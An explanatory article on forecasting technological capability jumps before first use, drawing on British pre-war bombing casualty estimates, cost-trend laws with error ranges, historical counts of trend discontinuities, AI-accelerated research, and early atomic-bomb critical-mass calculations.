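# Forecasting capability jumps in new technologies before their first use

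## What it means to forecast a capability before first use

Forecasting a capability before first use means judging what a new technology will do before anyone has used it for its real purpose, outside tests and demonstrations. Armed forces do this when they decide what to build and what to defend against, and governments and companies do it when they plan for a technology still in development. The hardest cases involve a capability jump, a gain in capability well above what the technology's earlier trend implied. A technological surprise, by contrast, is a gap between the capability people expected and the capability they found. A surprise can occur without a jump if the technology improved steadily but the forecast was wrong.

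British planning for air raids before the Second World War had a gap of this kind. The government knew that an enemy might bomb London, but it had to guess what a large bomber force would do to a city. *The Expected Attack*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's 1950 official history of Britain's wartime social services, describes how officials made that guess. Their forecast combined the tons of bombs an enemy could drop in a day with the casualties each ton would cause. The Air Staff based its casualty rate on eighteen German raids on London in 1917–18, in which about 128 aeroplanes reached the capital. The night raids had caused 52 casualties per ton, the two day raids 121, and the raids on Britain as a whole only 16. The Air Staff settled on 50 per ton for crowded areas. Its tonnage estimate rose with German rearmament, from 100 tons on the first day in the 1924 forecast to 644 tons a day in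 1937, with a possible opening attack of 3,500 tons.

Officials then multiplied the expected tonnage of bombs by the expected casualties per ton. In 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British war planning, assumed a sixty-day attack that would kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000, as Titmuss reports in *The Expected Consequences*. That is close to the 1.9 million casualties that result from sixty days of bombing at 644 tons a day and fifty casualties per ton. The government also expected panic. An official inquiry had concluded that the effect of bombing on morale would be "out of all proportion to the material effect", as quoted in *Air Raid Casualties in the First World War* (2015), a post on the British government's history blog. In 1938 a group of London psychiatrists thought that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one.

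In *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter, Titmuss set the forecasts beside the outcome:

| | Forecast before the war | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs on London | Close to 10,000 tons in the first fortnight | Under 10,000 tons from piloted aircraft in the whole war |
| Casualties per ton | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 in large cities, 1940–41 |
| Civilians killed in Britain | 600,000 in sixty days | About 60,000 in the whole war |
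| People made homeless | Planners overlooked the scale of the problem | About 2,250,000 by June 1941 |

The upper figure of 72 casualties per ton came from a few raids on Barcelona in March 1938, when 42 tons of bombs reportedly caused 3,000 casualties. Titmuss thought the gap between forecast and outcome was too wide to explain by statistics alone. He pointed to shelters and evacuation, exaggerated ideas of German strength, and a lack of research on high-explosive bombs, which the government had been unwilling to fund. The forecast also became harder to question as it was used. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the multiplier of fifty came from, and the Ministry of Health was in no position to dispute the Air Staff's figures. The national ratio of 16, which the Air Staff had passed over, fell within the range that the cities experienced. This was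 partly luck, because the ratio averaged crowded London with much emptier places.

### Three separate questions

A forecaster may have to predict whether and when a new technology will exist, how well it will perform, or what effect it will have. The same forecaster can answer one of these questions well and another badly.

Forecasts of whether and when a capability will exist are the easiest to judge, because events eventually settle them. On October 9, 1903, the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years to develop. John and Stein (2010), in *Report of the Defense Science Board 2008 Summer Study on Capability Surprise*, compare that prediction with Orville Wright's diary entry for the same day, which records that the brothers had begun assembling the aircraft they would fly that December.

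Performance is what a system does under measured conditions, such as the range of an aircraft, the yield of a bomb or the score of a program on a test. Effect is what the system changes in war, work or society once people use it and others respond. A bomber's load is part of its performance, but the number of people it kills also depends on how many are in shelters, whether the raid comes by day or night, and how many families have already left the city. British investigators found that day raids in 1940–43 caused roughly fifty percent more casualties per ton than night raids, even though both used the same kinds of bombs.

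The 1937 tonnage estimate shows how quickly a forecaster moves from estimating performance to predicting what people will do. The Air Staff first estimated that Germany had 1,710 bombers able to carry 2,250 tons a day. It subtracted a third for bombers that Germany would send against France, then more for British fighters, ground defences, counter-attacks, bad weather and wastage, which left 644 tons a day. Most of those deductions were guesses about what people on both sides would choose to do, so even perfect knowledge of the aircraft would have been little help in making them.

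Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, sort surprises by the stage at which they appear: a technology's emergence, timing, application, spread and later consequences. The first two stages concern the question of existence, and the other three concern the question of effect. They suggest that the greatest risk may lie in effects, through unplanned uses and slow systemic disruption, more than in any particular advance that nobody forecast. Their cases fit this claim, and include hobby drones that soldiers used to spot for artillery and a printing press that took decades to spread across Europe. However, they chose the cases to illustrate a framework and did not count how often each kind of surprise occurs.

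### Surprise in both directions

A technology can surprise people by doing less than they expected, though they tend to use the word "surprise" for one that does more. The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study for the US Army, defines surprise as a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience, which covers both cases. *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* (2026), by the weapons researcher Tracy, explicitly distinguishes the two and applies the distinction to several Russian missiles and bombs in Ukraine. Tracy also gives a civilian example of underestimation. Spectators laughed at the air-filled bicycle tyre when it first appeared on a racing track in the late nineteenth century, but it outpaced every rival, and soon all serious racers used it.

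A single forecast can overestimate one effect and underestimate another. British planners greatly overestimated deaths from bombing and gave too little thought to people who would survive but lose their homes. Titmuss calculated that for every civilian killed, bombing drove thirty-five from their homes. Planners had prepared for mass burial and issued a million burial forms by April 1939, but the scale of homelessness surprised them.

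Tracy argues that new technologies often disappoint because their promoters gain attention and funding from large claims, and he extends the point to researchers whose grants depend on the same programmes. The National Academies committee worries more about underestimation, because it considers a missed innovation more likely to harm national security than a failed one. Both can be right, since Tracy's claim is about how often an error occurs and the committee's is about how much harm it does. But it is easy to miss some of the harm that overestimation does. Churchill later wrote that ministers in the 1930s had to imagine slaughter in London "if we quarrelled with the German dictator". A forecast of deaths that was ten times too high therefore affected British foreign policy as well as the supply of hospital beds.

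### Where surprise comes from

The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense, studied the subject in the summer of 2008. John and Stein, who chaired the work, name three sources of surprise:

- **New technology.** An adversary adapts a technology that nobody has used before. Either the other side does not know of it, which the board considers uncommon, or it does not believe the adversary would use it.
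- **Faster fielding.** An adversary turns known technology into a working military capability much sooner than expected. Observers often assume that a rival's procurement is as slow as their own.
- **New use of old equipment.** An adversary changes its tactics and leaves its hardware much as it was. The roadside bombs of the Iraq war relied on old technology, and their widespread use still affected American public support for the war.

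The panel that studied military operations remarks that armed forces are "rarely surprised by the existence of a new technology". More often they know about the technology but misjudge how soon a rival will have it or how the rival will use it. John and Stein think people can usually imagine the surprising event, and that the biggest problem is their failure to decide which of the many possibilities to act on, and how far. The board's panels worked from case histories, including that of the Soviet satellite Sputnik, so these are judgements based on experience, not statistics. The technology panel also warned that purely technical surprise should become more likely as research spreads to more countries.

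The National Academies committee uses a slightly different list, taken from the US Defense Intelligence Agency. It too includes breakthroughs, unexpectedly fast progress and inventive use of existing tools, and it adds the exposure of an advance that a rival had kept secret. The committee's example is Britain's breaking of the German Enigma cipher with the help of an early computing machine, which Britain did not admit existed until the mid-1970s.

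The board's three sources leave out a case that matters a great deal for forecasting, in which a technology arrives on time and in the expected role but works much better or worse than people thought. The board was advising on threats, and a rival's weapon that disappoints is not a threat. But for anyone deciding what to build, technologies that disappoint are at least half the problem.

### Readiness, and the step to first use

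Engineers' standard scale for a technology's maturity is the Technology Readiness Level (TRL). It runs from 1 to 9, and the National Academies' *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels* defines each level. At level 1, researchers have observed and reported a basic principle. Levels 2 and 3 cover the concept and a first proof that its critical function works. Components must then work in a laboratory (level 4) and in a relevant environment (level 5), and a prototype must work in a relevant environment (level 6) and an operational one (level 7). The finished system is qualified by test and demonstration at level 8 and proven in real operations at level 9.

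The sensor of a heat-seeking missile, for example, is at level 4 when it is wired together on a bench and follows a hot lamp across the laboratory. The complete missile is at level 8 when it has passed its trial firings on a range. It reaches level 9 only after a crew has fired it at a real enemy and it has worked. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* requires successful operation "in an actual mission" for level 9, and GAO's *Technology Readiness Levels*, from the audit office of the US Congress, likewise requires success in the intended environment. First use is the attempt to get from level 8 to level 9, and it can fail.

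The scale grades the evidence behind a technology, not its performance or effect, so a mediocre missile can reach level 9 as well as a superb one. A level also does not carry over to a new version. The National Academies' *Grading NASA's Solar System Exploration Program*, which adapts a 1995 white paper by John Mankins of NASA, gives the example of a new engine for a reusable launch vehicle already in service. The engine starts again at whatever level its own evidence supports. The same caution applies to the bomber. Aircraft had bombed London in 1917–18, so bombing itself was proven, but those aircraft were few and slow, and many of their bombs failed to explode. A modern air force attacking one city for weeks was close to a new system, with very little real experience behind it.

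First use is special partly because of this shortage of trials. Tracy observes that weapons spend long periods in development, when little physical evidence is available to check forecasts, and that short wars then test those forecasts. A car maker learns from customers every week, while an air force may wait twenty years for new evidence. That evidence may come from another country's war, as it did for the British when forty-two tons of bombs fell on Barcelona.

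Rivals also hide what evidence there is. The American developers of stealth aircraft, which reflect very little radar energy, worked at remote sites, at night and never under a full moon, according to John and Stein. Secrecy can also mislead the side that practises it. The National Academies committee recounts the case of chaff, the strips of metal that aircraft release to confuse radar. Germany tested the idea during the Second World War but abandoned it for fear that the British would find out and develop their own. The British developed it anyway and used it against German radar. The Germans understood the physics but were surprised because they had stopped preparing for the weapon.

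A government may overstate a weapon's capability to frighten an enemy, and a contractor may overstate it to win an order. Outsiders therefore have to correct for both concealment and exaggeration, often without knowing which applies. Even an honest and thorough test by the developer cannot fully establish the weapon's effect, because that effect depends partly on how the people it is used against respond, and before first use they have had no reason to respond in earnest.

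Without a real trial, forecasters use different methods for different questions. They can extrapolate a measured trend to estimate when a technology will reach a given level of performance, as long as the trend holds. They can use physical theory to estimate performance, or set a ceiling on it, before anyone has built the device. Expert opinion mostly helps them judge whether and when a technology will exist. Intelligence analysts try to learn the same about a rival's technology, and how well it performs. Tests measure performance directly, under conditions the testers choose. To forecast a technology's effect, forecasters mainly use wargames, in which people play out both sides of an imagined conflict, and the record of earlier wars. To judge performance, AI developers can also fit formulas that predict some of a model's results before training it, and test the finished model repeatedly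 and cheaply before release.

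## Extrapolating a measured trend, and how often trends break

The simplest way to forecast a technology is to plot its past measurements against time and extend the curve. The forecaster needs a quantity that means the same thing across generations of the technology, such as the cost of a watt of solar capacity, but does not need to know how the technology works. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, sorts the usual curves into exponential laws, experience curves and S-shaped curves. An S-shaped curve rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens as the technology nears a limit, while the other two have no built-in limit.

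### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who later led the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit would double about every two years. Forecasters now use the name Moore's law for any technology that improves by a roughly constant percentage each year. For costs, the formula is:

p(t) = p(0) × e^(μt)

Here p(t) is the cost of one unit in year t, and μ, the drift, is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost. A drift of −0.10 means the cost falls by nearly 10 percent a year.

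Wright's law is older. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright related the cost of an aeroplane to the number already built:

cost = B × (cumulative output)^(−w)

B is the cost of the first unit, and w determines how fast the cost falls. If w is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20 percent. The usual explanation is that workers gain experience, waste less material and get better tools. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright considered only improvements in manufacturing a fixed design. Forecasters have since applied his law to whole families of designs, which matters here because a capability jump usually comes with a new design.

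The two laws imply different policies. Under Moore's law costs fall over time, so a government that wants a cheaper technology can only wait, whereas under Wright's law it can bring the cost down sooner by ordering more. The data rarely show which law is right because, as the researcher Sahal noticed, both predict a steady decline in cost when output grows exponentially. If output grows at rate g, Wright's law predicts that cost falls exponentially at rate w × g. For example, if w is 0.32 and cumulative output doubles every three years, cost falls 20 percent every three years, or about 7 percent a year, as it could under Moore's law.

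Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these laws and four rival formulas on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. The cost and production data for each technology covered 10 to 39 years. The researchers made hindcasts by fitting each formula only to data from before a chosen past year, then comparing its forecasts with what followed.

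Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law came close behind. A formula based on annual output alone did worse over short periods. A formula that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. Output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, which confirmed Sahal's point. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

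Agreement between Moore's law and Wright's law is weak evidence that a forecast is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two laws' errors and finds that they usually have the same sign and a similar size, so when Moore's law predicts too much progress, Wright's law generally does too.

Forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law will diverge when production stops growing exponentially. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) calculate that at current growth rates solar and wind power would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so their growth must slow before then. Moore's law gives a median cost for solar electricity in 2050 of about $8 per megawatt-hour, while Wright's law, assuming plausible slower growth, gives $12 to $15.

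### How wide the error should be

A forecast of cost is of little use without an estimate of how wrong it may be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one for Moore's law. They treat the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift, which means that each year it changes by the drift plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The shocks n(t) have mean zero and standard deviation K. They accumulate, so a shortage that raises the cost one year also raises the starting point for every later year.

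To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster takes the average yearly change over the last m years and multiplies it by τ. The result can be wrong because τ new shocks will arrive, which adds a variance of K²τ. The estimate of the drift will also be slightly off. Its variance is K²/m, and multiplying the estimate by τ raises that to K²τ²/m. Adding the two parts gives:

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

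Farmer and Lafond's figures for solar panels are a drift of −0.10 a year and a K of 0.15. A forecaster might have ten years of changes for a technology with these figures and want to forecast ten years ahead.

- **Median.** The logarithm of the cost should fall by 10 × 0.10 = 1. The median forecast is therefore e^(−1), or 37 percent of today's cost.
- **Variance.** This is 0.15² × (10 + 100/10) = 0.45, so the standard deviation is 0.67.
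- **95 percent range.** The logarithm should lie within 1.96 × 0.67 = 1.31 of its expected value. That gives a cost between about 10 percent and 137 percent of today's.

Even if a technology's cost has fallen steadily for a decade, there is therefore a real chance that it will cost more in ten years than it does now. Half of the variance in this example comes from uncertainty about the drift, and a longer record would reduce that uncertainty.

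Farmer and Lafond checked the formula with 6,391 hindcasts of up to twenty years on 53 technologies. The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. A year of unusually fast progress tended to follow another, so the shocks were not independent. When they allowed for this correlation, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. In the worked example, the correction widens the range to between about 6 percent and 211 percent of today's cost.

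Technologies also differ greatly in how fast and how steadily they change, as a few of Farmer and Lafond's estimates show:

| Technology | Years of data | Drift per year | Size of yearly shocks (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk (US) | 79 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| Solar panels | 34 | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| Transistors | 38 | −0.50 | 0.24 |
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −0.84 | 0.83 |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +0.13 | 0.22 |

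On average, the faster a technology improves, the larger its shocks, so the technologies most likely to worry a military planner are also the hardest to extrapolate.

The table includes nuclear electricity as a warning that costs do not always fall. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and excluded the 13 that had not clearly improved, among them nuclear power, whose costs rose. Their error formula therefore describes technologies that were already getting cheaper. Someone judging a technology before its first use does not yet know whether it will get cheaper.

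The solar forecasts are now old enough to check. In 2013 Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the average across countries at 9.7 cents in 2022, which is within that range but well above the central forecast. The comparison is rough because their average covers more than home systems and counts every country equally. They report that forecasts made with Farmer and Lafond's method have typically stayed within the 95 percent range. The large economic models used in climate policy did much worse in the past, substantially overestimating the cost of renewable energy. Farmer co-wrote all three papers, so he is assessing a method he helped invent, but anyone can check the underlying prices.

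Baumgärtner and Farmer also expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour. The cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4 percent a year since 1980, but the cost of installing and connecting them has not fallen. They suspect that larger turbines are harder to install, which cancels the gains from experience. As turbines get cheaper, installation and connection make up more of the total cost, so the total falls more slowly. A curve fitted to the total alone would miss this leveling off. Solar panels have stayed about the same size, and their installation costs have fallen as quickly as the cost of the panels.

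### Eight centuries of small arms

These tests all concern the cost of existing products. A forecaster of weapons usually cares more about performance, but few weapons have a single measure of it. In *Discovering a Regularity*, Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019) tried to construct one for weapons carried by a single foot soldier, from the medieval longbow to the assault rifle. Muzzle energy, the kinetic energy of the projectile as it leaves the weapon, shows no regular trend over the centuries. They therefore combined velocity V, effective range D, projectile mass M and rate of fire R, using data on more than 120 weapons.

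They assumed that the score was a product of powers of these properties, and fitted the powers and the curve over time together. The version they preferred is:

score = 1.1 × 10^(−6) × V^2.0 × D^2.35 × M^0.61 × R^0.39

log(score) = 1.0 + 8.27 × 10^(−6) × (year − 1200)²

Because of the squared term, the percentage gain per year keeps rising. Kott and colleagues believe this is the longest such trend reported for any technology. To test it, they refitted the formula using only weapons known in 1800, then only those known in 1900, and used each fit to forecast later weapons. The average error was about 11 percent. That figure appears to refer to the logarithm of the score. If so, an 11 percent error for a modern rifle means the predicted score is off by a factor of more than four.

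The fit is less impressive than it first looks, because Kott and colleagues chose the weights that made history look smooth. When they assumed ordinary exponential growth instead, rate of fire received almost no weight, a result they rejected as implausible to anyone who knows the weapons. They also tried two separate exponential trends with a break in 1832, around the time the percussion cap and the Minié ball appeared. That version fitted the whole record slightly better than the smooth curve but did worse in the hindcasts. The same eight centuries of data can therefore show one accelerating trend or a sharp break, depending on the type of curve fitted.

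Kott and colleagues forecast that the logarithm of the score will reach 6.97 in 2050, against 6.18 for the best weapon in their data. They asked whether known research could supply the difference of about 0.8. Ten percent more velocity would add 0.08, heavier bullets 0.16, and computer-aided aiming that extended effective range by 70 percent would add 0.54. The total of 0.78 is close to the target, but most of it depends on the assumed gain in range, which they thought could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 100 percent. Their formula also gives 6.49 for 2015, so the best existing weapon was already below the trend by a factor of about two. Part of the forecast gain would therefore only bring weapons back up to the trend, and they may instead be falling further below it.

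### Counting the breaks

Extrapolation fails worst when a technology makes a capability jump. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) is an attempt to count such jumps in history. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, started it to learn how likely AI was to advance abruptly. Its researchers looked for inventions that might have broken a trend, found historical data on a suitable metric, and estimated the earlier rate of progress. They measured each discontinuity by how many years ahead of that rate progress had moved.

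In their worked example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It also judges whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall plainly outside it, and calls the discontinuity robust if so. Of 38 trends, 20 had at least one discontinuity of more than ten years. Ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them one by one:

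| Event | Metric | Discontinuity in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing with a military payload | 351 |
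| George Washington Bridge | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of crossing with a military payload | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a broken trend. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from around 0.5 to 2 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful. Grace notes that they used a newly discovered source of energy, cost a huge amount to develop, and needed a minimum mass of material to work. Extrapolating from chemical explosives could not have predicted them, although physicists could calculate their yield from theory before any test.

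Several other jumps were easier to foresee, because a faster technology already existed but had not yet crossed a threshold it needed to compete. Aeroplanes improved for years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because they could not fly that far. The Wright brothers' first aircraft could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909. When aeroplanes gained the necessary range in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

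Missiles followed the same pattern. An unpowered projectile can cross the Atlantic only if it travels at about 7,000 knots, so the first missile to make the trip was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace argues that someone who watched rocket speeds rise faster than aircraft speeds could have forecast the jump. A trend in the leading technology can look smooth until a rival overtakes it, so forecasters need to track the rival's trend too, even while the rival is still useless for the task.

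Many famous inventions caused no large jump in progress. There was no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate in particle accelerators, telecommunications bandwidth, or American deaths from syphilis after penicillin arrived. The two AI cases showed no jump that large either. One was the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. The other was the error rate of AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, which AI Impacts compared with the previous two years of results.

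Two years is a very short record for estimating a rate of progress, so the AlexNet result shows little by itself. It also doesn't measure the network's consequences. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes the same network as a landmark that helped set off the rapid development of modern AI. A modest gain on a test can matter a great deal if it persuades researchers to change their methods.

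### How far to trust the count

AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain a break, and its researchers describe their result as a "loose upper bound" on how often similar trends break. Of the trends they studied, 32 percent had at least one large, robust discontinuity. The rate was about one discontinuity per thousand years of each trend, which is low partly because some trends cover thousands of years with poor data.

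Whether a technology breaks a trend often depends on the metric. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in explosive energy per weight. AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar, though it calls the evidence weak. Both metrics can matter to a planner, because weight determines whether an aircraft can carry the bomb and cost determines how many a country can afford.

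How large an advance the first transatlantic telegraph was depends almost as much on the choice of measure. It took 16 hours to send a 98-word message. That was a huge advance for short messages, but a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

The choice of curve can matter just as much. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and AI Impacts compared it with British warships because it lacked a better record. If warship size was growing linearly or exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend. But the warship data fit a hyperbola better, a curve that accelerates towards infinity at a fixed date, here the late 1860s. On that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

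A large discontinuity in performance can also have little effect. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. The Paris Gun fired shells about 25 miles into the air, against an earlier record of about one mile, but its shells were small and it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone wanted one. If so, the altitude record depended on what armies wanted as well as what engineers could build.

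Some apparent jumps are better described as a change in the rate of progress. The highest superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the discoveries of 1986 and 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Record airspeed grew by 16 miles per hour a year until a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, broke the record in 1956, and by 129 miles per hour a year after that. A forecaster who corrected for the jump but kept the old rate of progress would soon have been wrong again.

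Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, tried to avoid the selection problem by surveying fifty technologies that he considered a roughly random sample. He judged that twelve had probably had a big discontinuity, among them aviation, radar, printing and transistors. Allowing for doubtful cases, he put the chance that a technology ever has one at 8 to 24 percent. That is below AI Impacts' 32 percent, as one would expect, since he did not choose the technologies for their breaks. But for technologies that do break, he estimated a rate of about 1 percent a year, against 0.2 percent for the comparable trends in AI Impacts' study.

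The higher yearly rate is probably closer to what a planner needs because it depends less on ancient records, but it uses looser definitions. Sempere classified whole technologies by judgement rather than measuring each one in years of progress. He defended his entry for radar, which improved through several wartime versions, partly by pointing to the decline of German submarines after its deployment. That decline is evidence that radar affected the war, but a technology can have such an effect while its performance improves smoothly.

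These counts may seem to conflict with Farmer and Lafond's finding that breaks in their data were neither large nor common enough to ruin the forecasts, but the difference is probably mostly due to what each study measured. Farmer and Lafond used the cost of products that whole industries made, over periods of a few decades. AI Impacts mostly used records, which a single ship, gun or bridge can break. An army facing a new weapon is closer to the AI Impacts case, since one working device may be enough to surprise it.

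### If research itself speeds up

Extrapolation assumes that the process behind a trend will carry on much as before. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, argue that AI is undermining this assumption for other technologies. Writing from Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, they ask what an analyst would have forecast in 2010 or 2015 from the progress made by then:

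- **Protein structure.** Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy in predicting the shapes of the hardest proteins rose from about 14 to 32 percent. At that rate, the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold would have arrived in the 2070s.
- **Weather simulation.** The AI model FourCastNet reportedly ran 45,000 times faster than traditional methods. If computing speed doubled every 18 months, hardware alone would have delivered that gain in about 2045.
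- **Materials.** Researchers had been finding about 2,500 new stable inorganic compounds a year. AI produced nearly 400,000, which would have taken about 160 years at the old rate.

These comparisons have the same weaknesses as AI Impacts' list. Generous and colleagues picked three successes and did not count the fields in which AI did not change the trend. The metrics also favour AI, since a list of stable compounds is far from better tank armour and the weather comparison measures speed, not accuracy. Generous and colleagues acknowledge that, to their knowledge, AI had not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority. Still, the protein case is hard to dismiss, because scientists had used its metric for two decades before AlphaFold.

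Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI extend the argument with a hypothetical about submarines, whose safety depends on being hard to detect. They suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. Before the last of twelve planned *Columbia*-class submarines had first deployed, sensing would reach the level once expected fifty years after that submarine's retirement. They write that no existing institution is ready for "a century of military science occurring every decade".

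Pruet and colleagues assume the tenfold figure for illustration, and do not show that undersea sensing would respond to AI in this way. Research on sensors also needs sea trials and manufacturing, which may not speed up as much as calculation does. But the example does show a gap in the statistics. Farmer and Lafond's error range allows for random shocks and a poor estimate of the drift, but not for a change in the true drift. If the drift in the worked example rose tenfold, the cost would fall far below the bottom of the range within a few years.

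Wright's law might hold up better than Moore's law if AI systems multiply the amount of research done each year. Progress could look abrupt when plotted against time but remain steady when plotted against total research effort. Forecasters would then have to measure and predict that effort, which is harder than counting years.

Forecasters would also have to decide how much of the past to use. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved as they lengthened the record from 4 years of changes to 16, which suggests that the drift had been fairly stable. If AI changes the drift, older data would be misleading and forecasters would have to rely on a short recent record. In the worked example, cutting the record from ten years to five widens the corrected range from 6–211 percent of today's cost to roughly 5–300 percent.

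## Calculating a weapon's power from physical theory

Physicists predicted the atomic bomb five years before the first test, even though its explosive power was about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend. They put constants from small laboratory experiments into equations they already trusted and calculated how a device nobody had built would behave. This kind of forecast can be made without past examples of the technology, but it requires accurate constants and a complete list of the processes that matter. Nuclear physicists sometimes lacked one or the other.

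### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Physicists learned in early 1939 that a uranium nucleus can split and release energy. Splitting also releases neutrons that can split other nuclei, so a large enough piece of the right material will sustain a chain reaction. The smallest amount that will do so is called the critical mass. Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee physicist in Birmingham, derived a formula for it that year. The formula gave a critical mass of tons for ordinary uranium, which seemed to rule out a weapon. His colleague Otto Frisch then asked what the critical mass would be for pure uranium-235, the form that makes up about 0.7 percent of natural uranium.

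The answer was about a pound. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, explained to the British government what this implied:

- **Power.** A bomb would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and probably destroy the centre of a big city.
- **Radiation.** The area would stay deadly for days, and wind could carry lethal contamination several miles.
- **Production.** Separating the uranium-235 would be slow and difficult, but the cost was "certainly not prohibitive".
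- **Defence.** No shelter could protect people on a large scale, so the best reply was the threat of a similar bomb.

Frisch and Peierls were right that a bomb was feasible, but their figure for the uranium-235 needed was about 77 times too low. Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, compares their 0.6 kg with the modern value of 46 kg for a sphere of pure uranium-235. They had greatly overestimated how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, apparently because they relied on a Paris experiment that had measured something else. This made the radius of their sphere about four times too small, and the mass of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius.

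Frisch and Peierls called the critical size "the only uncertainty" in their conclusions and proposed separating a small amount of uranium to settle it. They had correctly identified the weakest part of their forecast but were far too confident in it.

James Chadwick, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, spotted the mistake before anyone had separated the uranium. He knew of an American measurement that implied a much lower value for the doubtful constant, but he suspected that this value was too low because it was far below the theoretical limit. He thought the true value probably lay between the measurement and the limit, which was correct, and he started experiments in Liverpool to find it.

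The forecast of a capability jump was still right despite such a large error because the jump was much larger than the error. A pound of uranium that releases the energy of 1,000 tons of dynamite is about two million times as powerful as the same weight of dynamite. If it took 46 kg to release that much energy, the uranium would still be more than 20,000 times as powerful as its weight in dynamite.

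The forecast of when a bomb could be built was less reliable. Frisch and Peierls thought that separating enough uranium would take several months in the most favourable circumstances. Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, only began to receive metal spheres of enriched uranium in October 1944.

By 1941 the MAUD Committee, which the British government had set up to study whether an atomic bomb was feasible, judged a bomb "practicable and likely to lead to decisive results in the war". James Chadwick told American visitors that there was a 99 percent chance of an explosion if pure uranium-235 became available. A review by the US National Academy of Sciences reached the same conclusion as the committee. The two reviews were not fully independent, since American scientists had attended some of the British meetings.

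Los Alamos then spent two years refining its values for the constants. According to Mark Chadwick, the uncertainties often exceeded 25 to 50 percent at the start and had often fallen below 5 to 10 percent by 1945. The estimated critical masses rose and fell during this work. The laboratory's first estimates were close to its last ones, but only because several errors cancelled out. A forecaster can therefore get the right answer from wrong inputs, and would be unwise to trust those inputs for the next problem.

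### Guesses before the Trinity test

The United States set off the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, in New Mexico on July 16, 1945. By then few physicists doubted that a chain reaction was possible in principle. They were much less sure of the yield, the total energy of the explosion in tons of TNT. In outline, it is a simple product:

yield = mass of fuel × share of the fuel that fissions × energy per unit of mass

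The first and third terms were well known. The second depended on how far the reaction would get before the explosion blew the fuel apart, which nobody had observed.

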